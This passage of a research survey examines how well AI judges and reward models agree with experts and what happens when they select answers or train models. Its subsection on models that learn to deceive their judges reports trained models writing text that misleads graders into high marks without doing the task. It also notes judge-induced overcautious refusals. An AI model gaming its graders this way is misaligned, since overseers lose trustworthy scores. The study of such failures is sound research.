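On all seven panels with ordered levels, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For the essays, the average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors. Agreement between two judges from different companies is therefore weak evidence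 that either is right.

Noisy human labels could produce some of this pattern, because two good judges will agree with each other more than with labels from people who rate inconsistently. This explanation is plausible for four of the six panels that had several raters, where judges agreed with the labels more closely than a single rater agreed with the other raters. It doesn't explain the pattern on the essays, where the raters agreed with one another much more than the judges agreed with them. The seven panels don't include HealthBench, so the comparison doesn't show that judges agree more with one another than with physicians.

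### Legal writing

Lawyers also grade legal work against criteria, but these often require judgement, such as deciding whether an argument supports its conclusion. *PLawBench* had three legal experts grade each response in a sample, then measured how well each AI judge's scores correlated with theirs. GPT-5.1 had the highest correlation for case analysis, at 0.81, but the lowest for legal consultation, at 0.47. Qwen3-Max had a higher correlation for consultation (0.85) than for case analysis (0.61). Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which became the benchmark's judge, had correlations of 0.81 for case analysis, 0.86 for consultation and 0.72 for drafting documents.

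If these results are right, a judge that is accurate on one kind of legal work may be inaccurate even on another kind of legal work. But the benchmark has only 60 consultation questions and 40 drafting questions. A sample of a tenth, the researchers' minimum, would include only six consultations and four documents. Large differences between judges could arise by chance in samples that small.

In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models draft the rulings of Chinese appeal courts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the drafts from 0 to 5, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The correlation between DeepSeek's scores and the experts' was 0.77 for whether the ruling matched the real court's decision, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for the use of statutes and 0.45 for the facts. Agreement was probably easiest on whether the ruling matched, because the drafts could be checked against the real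 decision and DeepSeek had to give zero to any that decided the case the wrong way. The low correlation for facts is more surprising, since facts are usually easier to check than reasoning.

The kappa was 0.45 on whether the appeal court should uphold or reverse the earlier judgment. That is moderate agreement by the usual bands, though Yang and colleagues call it "substantial agreement". With 50 cases, the true kappa could be from about 0.2 to 0.7.

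The largest disagreement between an AI judge and experts comes from a Polish professional examination. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, write a ruling on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had the official examiners grade rulings by three models out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then graded the same rulings using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The examiners gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 to Bielik, a small Polish model. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85.

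The scores differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave every ruling 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every ruling 28. The rulings cited articles that don't exist and misapplied real ones. The scores for language, worth 10 points, were much closer. The examiners gave 7, 7 and 3, while GPT-4o gave 8 to each. The examiners themselves first thought the rulings looked legally sound and found the faults only when they read more closely.

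GPT-4o had done very well on a legal task in the same project that was easier to check. It had extracted simple facts from 101 earlier cases, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body, with an average accuracy of 97.7%. That figure is less impressive because many of these facts were the same in nearly every case. Still, someone who judged GPT-4o's legal ability by this result would not have expected it to pass three failing rulings. It passed them even though its prompt included the correct analysis, so a reference may help less when the judge compares long arguments than when it compares short answers.

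The three pairs of scores also show that correlation is a weak measure of agreement because it ignores how lenient a judge is overall. The correlation between the examiners' marks and GPT-4o's is 0.80, about the same as Gemini's with the experts on case analysis in *PLawBench*, and it would still be 0.80 if GPT-4o added 50 points to every mark. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to rank outputs, but it would matter to someone who needs to know whether a legal document is fit to use.

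Three rulings and one judge from 2024 are very little evidence about current judges. The examiners' marks may not be fully reliable either. They seem to have known that models wrote the rulings, which could have made them stricter. The paper also contradicts itself about the correct panel size, faulting Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one. A few such marking errors could not explain a gap of 51 to 77 points.

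### The same judges on many tasks

Studies of a single field use different judges, prompts and measures, so any of these may explain a difference between fields. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* by testing 11 models on 20 human-labelled datasets containing more than 70,000 items in total. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is different from the test called JudgeBench. Experts labelled some of the datasets and non-experts labelled the others.

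GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was highest (0.84) for judging which of two answers better followed an instruction. For judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, its kappa was 0.72, close to the 0.74 that Bavaresco and colleagues estimated for individual people. Its kappa was only 0.05 on one set of chatbot conversations, where people had 0.58, and was lowest (−0.24) for judging the safety of conversations, where people had 0.27.

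Some of the low figures reflect refusals to judge. Many models responded to medical and safety questions with an explanation instead of a verdict, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable responses with random ones. Newer models may give verdicts more often.

In four of the datasets, the judge rated a model's step-by-step reasoning, which allows a closer comparison between mathematics and other subjects. GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings was 0.82 for school mathematics, 0.57 for questions about passages containing numbers, 0.57 for common-sense questions about stories and 0.49 for whether one sentence follows from another. The other five models that responded most reliably also did best on mathematics. This supports the argument that tests on checkable tasks make judges look better than they are, since only the subject changed. But these four datasets have no estimate of human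 agreement, so the correlations may be lower in the other subjects because the people rating them were less consistent.

On datasets with graded scores, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, while experts apply stricter standards. They call this explanation speculative, and the experts and non-experts rated different datasets. If they are right, validating a judge against inexpensive non-expert labels would overstate its agreement with experts such as doctors or lawyers.

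### Comparing the results

The table shows how closely AI judges agreed with qualified people and, where available, how closely those people agreed with one another. The rows use different measures, so a kappa of 0.82 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 89%.

| Task | Who supplied the labels | Sample | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Human graders | 292 proofs | 89.3% | 90.4%, on a different set of proofs |
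| Scientific laws: validity | Five researchers | 135 items | Kappa 0.82 | Kappa 0.82–0.91 |
| Scientific laws: structure | Five researchers | 135 items | Weighted kappa 0.84 | Weighted kappa 0.74–0.90 |
| Scientific laws: recall from memory | Five researchers | 135 items | Kappa 0.77 | Kappa 0.62–0.88 |
| Research reports, single criteria | Two groups of trained annotators | 1,615 cases | 94.7% balanced accuracy | 94.5% against the final labels |
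| Coding logs, single criteria | Two groups of trained annotators | 843 cases | 89.4% balanced accuracy | 90.5% against the final labels |
| Medical replies, single criteria | Physicians | One of nine panels, 5,003 verdicts in all | 70–80% | – |
| Learners' essays | Essay raters | One of the same nine panels | 14–30% exact matches | 51.4% exact matches |
| Legal analysis, drafting and consultation | Three legal experts per response | At least a tenth of 850 questions | Correlations 0.81, 0.72 and 0.86 | – |
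| Appeal court rulings | Four legal experts | 50 cases | Kappa 0.45 on the outcome, correlations 0.45–0.77 on quality | – |
| Polish examination | Official examiners | 3 rulings | 85–90 points from the judge, 8–37 from the examiners | – |

Judges come closest to qualified people on narrow questions, such as whether a proof is valid or a report meets a stated criterion. They are further off when they must decide how serious a fault is or what a level on a scale means. This fits the idea that judges become less accurate as work becomes less like checkable tasks, but the judges differ from row to row. GPT-4o graded the Polish rulings and three inexpensive models rated the essays, while each RuVerBench figure comes from the best of 18 models. A stronger judge might have done much better on the rulings and essays.

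Four of the rows have no figure for how closely the experts agree with each other, which sets the ceiling for how closely a judge can be expected to agree with them. Without that figure, a correlation of 0.7 could mean that the judge is poor or that the experts disagree about what makes a good legal document.

Choosing a judge and measuring its accuracy on the same cases also overstates its accuracy. Suppose three judges are each right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best score among them on a sample of 50 cases will be about 80% on average, five points too high. This could affect *PLawBench*, which chose the best of three judges on a small sample and reported its agreement on the same sample. It matters less for RuVerBench, where picking the best of 18 equally good judges on 1,615 cases would add only about one point.

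Published checks may also be more favourable than typical ones. Huang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the *PLawBench* team all needed a working judge for their own benchmarks. If a judge had disagreed badly with the experts, the researchers would probably have changed the judge or its instructions before publishing. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the HealthBench team refined its criteria to suit its AI grader. This is good practice if it makes the criteria clearer, but the agreement then applies to criteria chosen partly because a judge could apply them. A developer who writes new criteria for a different kind of medical question can't assume the same accuracy.

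Selection could also work the other way, since a dramatic failure like the one in Poland is easier to publish than an unremarkable result. Researchers have less reason to favour either outcome if they set out to test judges and have no benchmark of their own that depends on the answer. Bavaresco and colleagues did the broadest study of this kind and found both good and very poor agreement with the same models.

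## What happens when judges select answers or train models

Developers use judges to improve outputs, and a judge's agreement with experts is only indirect evidence that it will do so. The direct test is to let the judge select answers or train a model, then grade the results. These experiments also bear on the selection-bias argument, because if accuracy on checkable tasks were no guide to other work, it would not predict which judges produce models that people like.

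### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In 2024, Frick and colleagues ran this experiment to find out which scores on their test, PPE, predict anything useful. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models scored every answer. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's top-scoring answer, labeled "chosen", with a random answer from the same reward model's ranking, labeled "rejected". They then trained nine copies of the Llama model that differed only in which reward model's pairs they were trained on. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

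Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the copies' answers and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The table shows the resulting ratings alongside three of the reward models' PPE scores. The original model was rated 1178, and each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Rating of the copy it trained | Agreement with human votes | Correctness, average of five sets | Correctness, mathematics only |
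|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 69% | 79% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 62% | 71% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 60% | 73% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 64% | 68% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 61% | 71% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 61% | 70% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 56% | 63% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 63% | 70% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 61% | 65% |

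Frick and colleagues found that the best predictor of a copy's rating was how often its reward model agreed with individual human votes. Correctness scores also predicted the ratings well, and mathematics was the best predictor among the correctness sets. In the table, the correlation with the ratings is 0.71 for human votes, 0.60 for the five correctness sets together and 0.75 for mathematics alone. The other correctness sets range from 0.49 for exam questions down to about 0.15 for science and for instruction following.

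This is evidence against the strong version of the selection-bias argument. Visitors asked whatever they liked, yet accuracy on competition mathematics predicted their votes about as well as accuracy on earlier human votes did. A developer with only the mathematics scores would have chosen well among these nine, since the top scorer trained the best copy and the two lowest scorers trained two of the three worst. For OffsetBias, the correctness labels were clearly the better guide. It agreed with human votes slightly less often than a baseline that favours longer answers, but it had the second-highest correctness average and trained the fourth-best copy.

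These correlations come from only nine models, however. The true correlation behind the 0.71 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.75 is not meaningful. Removing just one model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the three correlations to 0.55 for human votes, 0.33 for correctness and 0.61 for mathematics.

The outcome measured was also popularity with visitors, some of whom asked about mathematics and code. An eighth of the training prompts came from mathematics and exam sets. No lawyers or writing teachers graded the trained copies of the model. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for the style of the answers, agreement with human votes predicted the ratings slightly less well, while correctness scores predicted them as well as before. They point out that the results apply to one starting model and one training method.

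RewardBench, the older test, did much worse. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower ratings for the trained copies. The researchers had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left only small differences between them, and with so few models the negative correlation could be due to chance. Even so, the ranking would not have helped a developer choose among its top models.

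PPE's correctness half, which is entirely checkable, predicted the ratings better than RewardBench, which also covers chat and safety, so checkable tasks don't explain RewardBench's weaker result. Frick and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using deliberately spoiled answers as the rejected ones. PPE's wrong answers are models' own mistakes, which are closer to the answers a reward model has to score in training.

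Another of their findings supports the selection-bias argument. A reward model's performance on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If so, a test that omits a whole kind of work may miss the reward model's most important weakness.

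### Choosing the best of several answers

PPE also measures how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matches the ranking by human votes. The closeness of that match had almost no correlation with the ratings of the trained copies. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it picked the preferred answer in only 56.6% of pairs, and the copy trained with it was one of the worst. Its errors on individual pairs mostly cancelled out over thousands of votes, which doesn't help a developer who acts on each verdict separately.

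The simplest case is best-of-N selection, where a judge picks one of several answers to the same prompt, such as one of four cover letters for the same job. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the dataset.

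The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers only 31.6% of the time, when a random pick would succeed about 25% of the time. Landesberg expresses the benefit as recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of judge's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best answers}-\text{quality of random picks}}$$

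Recovery is 0% for a judge that picks at random and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

An invented example shows how a judge can have high correlation but low recovery. A model writes three answers to each of three prompts, and true quality and the judge's scores both run from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | True quality of answers A, B, C | Judge's scores for A, B, C | Judge's pick | Quality of the pick |
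|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 90, 80, 70 | 90, 80, 80 | A | 90 |
| Cover letter | 60, 50, 40 | 50, 60, 50 | B | 50 |
| Sonnet about tax law | 30, 20, 10 | 20, 30, 20 | B | 20 |

Over all nine answers, the correlation between quality and score is 0.95. This is mostly because the judge gives high scores to the thank-you notes, which are good, and low scores to the sonnets, which are bad. That doesn't help it choose between three sonnets. The judge's picks have an average quality of 53.3. Random picks would average 50 and the best answers 60, so recovery is (53.3 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 33%.

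To measure how well a judge compares answers to the same prompt, as selection requires, we can subtract each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the correlation. In the example, this lowers the correlation from 0.95 to 0.29. In Landesberg's data, it fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's.

The same effect may have raised some of the correlations in expert checks of judges. If lawyers and an AI judge both give high marks to answers to easy questions and low marks to answers to hard ones, their scores will correlate even if they disagree about which of two answers to the same question is better. JudgeBench and PPE avoid this problem because each pair contains two answers to the same question.

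The scoring method was also part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in two thirds of the comparisons both answers got the same one, which left the choice to chance. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. So GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better, although its separate scores didn't show it. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test that compared all four answers with one another and took account of the cost.

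Including obvious cases in a test can make a judge look far better than it is at close ones. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had not improved. A developer whose model writes four competent drafts needs the figures without the bad answers. In a small trial with 24 prompts, where a single model wrote all four answers, the correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%.

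Better judges exist. Of five judges tested on the same 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a recovery of 69.4% and Llama 3.3 70B had 18.6%. All five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. These comparisons depend on the reference scores, which Landesberg takes as given and describes as proxies for true quality. A judge that resembled the source of those scores would look good for that reason alone.

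### When a less accurate judge trains a better model

Ties matter in training too. A common method, GRPO, has a model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues studied how this affects open-ended questions in medicine and science, using judges that graded answers against rubrics. In one version, the judge gave the usual true-or-false verdict on each criterion, and in the other, it rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met the criterion. If two answers about a child's fever both explain when to call a doctor, one vaguely and the other with exact temperatures, a true-or-false judge may pass both. A judge using the 0-to-10 scale could give the vague answer a 5 and the exact one a 9.

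They trained two small models in this way, with two different judges, and tested the results on four sets of questions. When the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a mid-sized open model, its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings they checked. But training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produced fewer ties and gave the models more to learn from. With a smaller and weaker judge, training on ratings produced the better model in only three of eight.

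The gains were small, at most about three points out of 100, and several were within the variation between repeated runs. In other comparisons, asking the judge to explain its verdict afterwards instead of beforehand generally improved both its accuracy and the trained models, while grading all the criteria at once tended to make both worse. So accuracy is useful evidence about a judge, but a developer who chose GPT-OSS-20B's scoring format by accuracy alone would probably have chosen the wrong one.

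The same researchers also tried best-of-N selection. With four answers to choose from, the judges' picks scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer, and with 40 answers the gain was 17.2 points. These gains aren't directly comparable to Landesberg's 21.0%, which is a share of the possible gain. The judges in medicine and science also had a rubric for each question, which GPT-5 did not.

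Judges that chose well among finished answers did not always choose well among unfinished ones. Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the most promising partial answers while a model was still writing, a method called beam search. On one set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 on its own but 40.5 when GPT-OSS-20B chose among four continuations at each step. A judge's usefulness can therefore depend on when a developer uses it, even if the subject and criteria stay the same.

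AI models, not people, did all the grading. The "correct" verdicts came from a majority of three stronger models, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B comes from the same family as one of the judges, so the two may favor the same answers. The results show which answers a stronger model rates highly, and a doctor or a scientist may want something different.

### Models that learn to deceive their judges

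A judge that selects answers can only choose among those a model would have written anyway. Training a model on the judge's scores changes what it writes, pushing it towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge rates highly by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high scores without doing the task well.

Liu and colleagues examined how well a judge's test results predict the quality of models trained with it. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on general user requests. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, using a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. They then trained models with each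 judge and used gpt-oss-120b to grade those models' answers.

Judges with very similar agreement led to opposite outcomes:

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | What happened to the trained models' scores under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Same judge with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rose, then fell sharply |
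| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the standard | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

All four judges gave the models they trained higher and higher scores. For models trained by the first three, the standard's scores eventually dropped, a sign that the models were exploiting errors particular to their judge. Only the fourth judge, which had the lowest agreement, seemed to succeed.

Its success was partly an illusion. A Llama model trained with this judge had learned to write text that misled judges into giving high marks without doing what the user had asked, and the researchers saw this in all 100 examples they inspected. The standard also gave such text high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

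The deception also worked on a judge not used in the training. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, ranking above Gemini 2.5. Two other models trained with the same judge as the small model did not do as well there, so this training doesn't always produce such a result. Still, the result is another reason to distrust agreement between AI judges.

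A test of agreement can't predict this behaviour, because its answers were produced before the training. JudgeBench has this limitation, and so does WritingPreferenceBench, although its tasks are open-ended. Testing judges on essays instead of mathematics would not solve the problem. The behaviour is easier to detect in mathematics, though, because a developer can check the final answer against a key, which persuasive text can't influence. For an essay, the developer needs people to read the outputs, and may not think to ask them while every automatic score is rising.

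### Gains that reach other kinds of task

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on mathematics with training on open-ended chat. The experiment shows how far a reward on one kind of task can improve performance on another, and any such improvement implies that the two tasks have something in common. But it tested the skills of trained models, not the accuracy of judges, so it can't show whether a judge's accuracy on one kind of task carries over to another.

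They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no prior training as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts at a time. They varied the prompts separately from the source of the reward, which was either an automatic verifier or a reward model. The last two columns below are win rates against another model's answers, as judged by Qwen2-72B.

| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
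|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat prompts improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised chat scores a lot from a very low start, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was less than half that of training on chat prompts with a reward model. More checkable data did not close the gap. A different model, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored about the same on chat (30.3% and 65.0%).

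We would expect this pattern from the selection-bias argument if judges resemble the models they grade. Some of the qualities that make a chat answer good also make a solution correct, but many do not, and rewarding correct answers does not train a model in those. The experiment does not show whether judges resemble the models in this way.

The third row bears more directly on reward models. On mathematics prompts, a reward model trained on human preferences did nearly as well as a verifier with the answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from those preferences. That would be transfer from preferences to checkable work, whereas a developer relying on JudgeBench needs transfer in the other direction. The transfer would also be easy to overstate, because these gains take little guidance to produce. Most of them appeared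 with only 1,000 prompts, and other researchers have found that some models improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

The chat scores come from an AI judge, and the work on deception shows that such scores can be badly misleading. Yin and colleagues checked whether the chat-trained model was winning because its answers were longer or more heavily formatted. After they adjusted for both, it still led the verifier-trained model on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8%.

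### What a model inherits from its judge

A judge also makes ordinary mistakes, even when no model is exploiting its weaknesses. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which of these mistakes a trained model carries over to new questions. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in 814 runs on short factual questions whose answers they could check. A model received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

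A judge's verdicts on individual answers, right or wrong, had little effect on how the model answered other questions. When the judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it but did no worse elsewhere. Even with a perfect answer key or a far stronger judge, the grader's knowledge accounted for corrections to only about one in a hundred answers on new questions.

A judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Its 750 training questions included 12 about such capitals that it answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals, none of which had been in the training questions. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals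 of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases where it had answered this way, so training had not erased the information.

The judge's strictness explains part of this. It was fairly confident in the answers it rejected. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set the threshold at about 98% to teach the model being trained to hold back when unsure. Models trained with an answer key, plus enough random rejections to make them equally cautious, refused 50% of the former capitals, about half as many as the judge-trained models did.

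To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 on former capitals. With all 12 accepted, Llama refused to name 31% of the capitals it had known. With four rejected, it refused 85%, and with all 12 rejected, 97%. With a less strict grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the refusal rate rose even more, from 5% to 90%.

Such a fault would barely show in a judge's overall accuracy. Eleven wrong verdicts in 750 lower accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, as would 11 errors on unrelated questions. The problem also did not show in the trained model's overall accuracy or its rate of "I don't know" answers. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss because the judges had the same doubts.

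The best protection is to break down a judge's errors by kind of question, but a developer can do this only for the kinds the test includes, so gaps in coverage are more serious than an average score suggests. For example, a test made of exam questions will not reveal that a judge wrongly marks down one kind of legal advice, and training with that judge could turn an occasional error into a regular one.

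That last step is a guess, because Yue and Vance did not test open-ended answers. They tried one other task, which concerned refusals, but the judges' rejections did not cluster by kind, so it did not settle the question. Their evidence on the form of answers is more relevant to essays and advice. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

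## Ways to validate a judge for open-ended work

To break down a judge's errors by kind of work, a developer needs trustworthy labels for each kind. For open-ended tasks, the most direct way to get them is to have qualified people label a random sample of the judge's verdicts from actual use. Other methods account for uncertainty in those people's ratings, get more information from each label, or try to validate the judge without human labels.

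A random sample of the judge's real verdicts, labeled by experts, has the right mix of tasks and shows how well the judge evaluates them. It also reflects what "better" means in practice, if the experts want the same things as the people who will rely on the judge.

### How many expert labels a developer needs

If experts agree with the judge on a share $p$ of $n$ sampled items, the usual 95% margin of error is

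$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 75% agreement on 200 items, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the true figure is probably between 69% and 81%. With 50 items, the margin is about 12 points, and a range of 63% to 87% is too wide to tell a mediocre judge from a good one. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. At 12 minutes per case, the pace of the RuVerBench annotators, 200 labels take 40 hours and 800 take 160 hours.

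A small sample can still expose a large failure. Suppose the 200 items are 50 letters, 50 summaries, 50 reports and 50 medical replies, and the judge agrees with the experts on 85% of the first three kinds but only 45% of the medical replies. Its overall agreement is 75%. The margin of error for the medical replies is 14 points, so the judge is almost certainly much worse at judging those than the rest.

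Agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge when faults are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can replace people in checking BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be grammatical and the other not. The human majority did not support the intended label in 5.5% of pairs, so a program that approved every pair would have agreed with the majority about 94.5% of the time. The models that chose between the two sentences agreed with the majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

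At that fault rate, a random sample of 200 items would contain only 11 faulty ones. If a judge caught two of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The developer can ask experts to check more of the outputs that look suspect, but must then correct the estimated detection rate for that selection, as Begg and Greenes did for medical tests.

A second expert should also label some of the same responses, to show how closely people agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, an expert labelled 320 responses from a random sample that covered different models, tasks and subjects. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52 for labels of what happened to the model's original claim,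 and the two experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. Without the second figure, the judge would have looked much less reliable than a person. The similar figures don't prove that the judge and the second expert made the same mistakes, and the human figure is uncertain because it is based on only 100 responses.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, expert labels cost about 16 times as much as judge scores. For a new kind of work, the paper recommends labeling many outputs at first, for example a quarter of 2,000, and using the results to work out how few labels later rounds need. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels an evaluation needs when it combines them with judge ratings. The paper keeps expert ratings as the standard for questions that involve values, such as safety and mental health.

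Labels from the target domain are usually better used to measure or adjust the judge there than to test whether results from elsewhere still hold. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that can prove that a confidence formula from another domain has failed. Even with 1,024 labels, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure, whereas they needed only 16 labels to fit a better formula. These results concern a judge's stated confidence, and measuring its accuracy would take more than 16 labels.

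### Allowing more than one right rating

Expert labels are less useful if the experts had to choose one rating when they thought two were reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of a different answer.

Suppose 100 people rate whether the forum comment "Nice work, genius" is toxic. It could be an insult or a joke between friends. The table compares it with a second comment that every rater is sure about, and assumes that people who find both ratings reasonable toss a coin when they must pick one.

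| | "Nice work, genius" | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only "toxic" reasonable | 30 | 45 |
| Consider only "not toxic" reasonable | 40 | 55 |
| Consider both reasonable | 30 | 0 |
| Choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 45 | 45 |
| Would accept "toxic" | 60 | 45 |

With a forced choice, the two comments get the same result. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half the raters could reasonably call toxic should remove the first and keep the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no amount of forced-choice data can recover this difference unless the options cover every case, such as by including a "maybe" for comments that could be either.

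Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. Suppose a judge interprets the first comment exactly as the raters do, but always answers "toxic" when both ratings are reasonable. It would answer "toxic" 60% of the time, while 55% of the people chose "not toxic". The moderator would be happy with "toxic", but a standard agreement score would count it as an error.

Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to select every rating they consider reasonable, and compare the judge with those sets. They tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For toxicity, the usual forced-choice method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the judges were compared with the sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. When the task was rating the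 fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude's estimate of how many summaries were fluent was 28 points closer to the human figure. On one task, however, both methods picked the same judge.

These rankings depend on an assumption about people's sets, because the researchers had only their forced choices. They modelled the sets by varying the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", over the range they had measured in the AI judges. If people resolve doubt very differently from models, a different judge could be best. The experiment does show that the choice of judge can depend on how people resolve doubt, which a developer can learn by asking them. In the simulations, having both forced choices and sets for 100 items worked almost as well as having sets for every item.

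This method addresses what "better" means but doesn't change the mix of tasks. It also works only with a fixed list of ratings, so it doesn't cover a judge that scores essays on a continuous scale.

### Correcting an average for the judge's errors

Developers often want to know what share of a model's outputs are good, without needing every verdict to be right. They can estimate this by correcting for the judge's error rates. The method that Lee and colleagues adapted from a 1978 paper on medical screening uses the formula

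$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of outputs the judge passes, $q_1$ is its sensitivity and $q_0$ is its specificity. Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 letters of advice. Experts label a sample and find that the judge passes 90% of the good letters and rejects 70% of the bad ones. The corrected share of good letters is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%. This matches the judge's count, since 90% of 500 good letters plus 30% of 500 bad ones is 600.

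If the developer had no expert labels and took the rates from a mathematics test instead, the result would be different:

| Error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated share of good letters |
|---|---|---|---|
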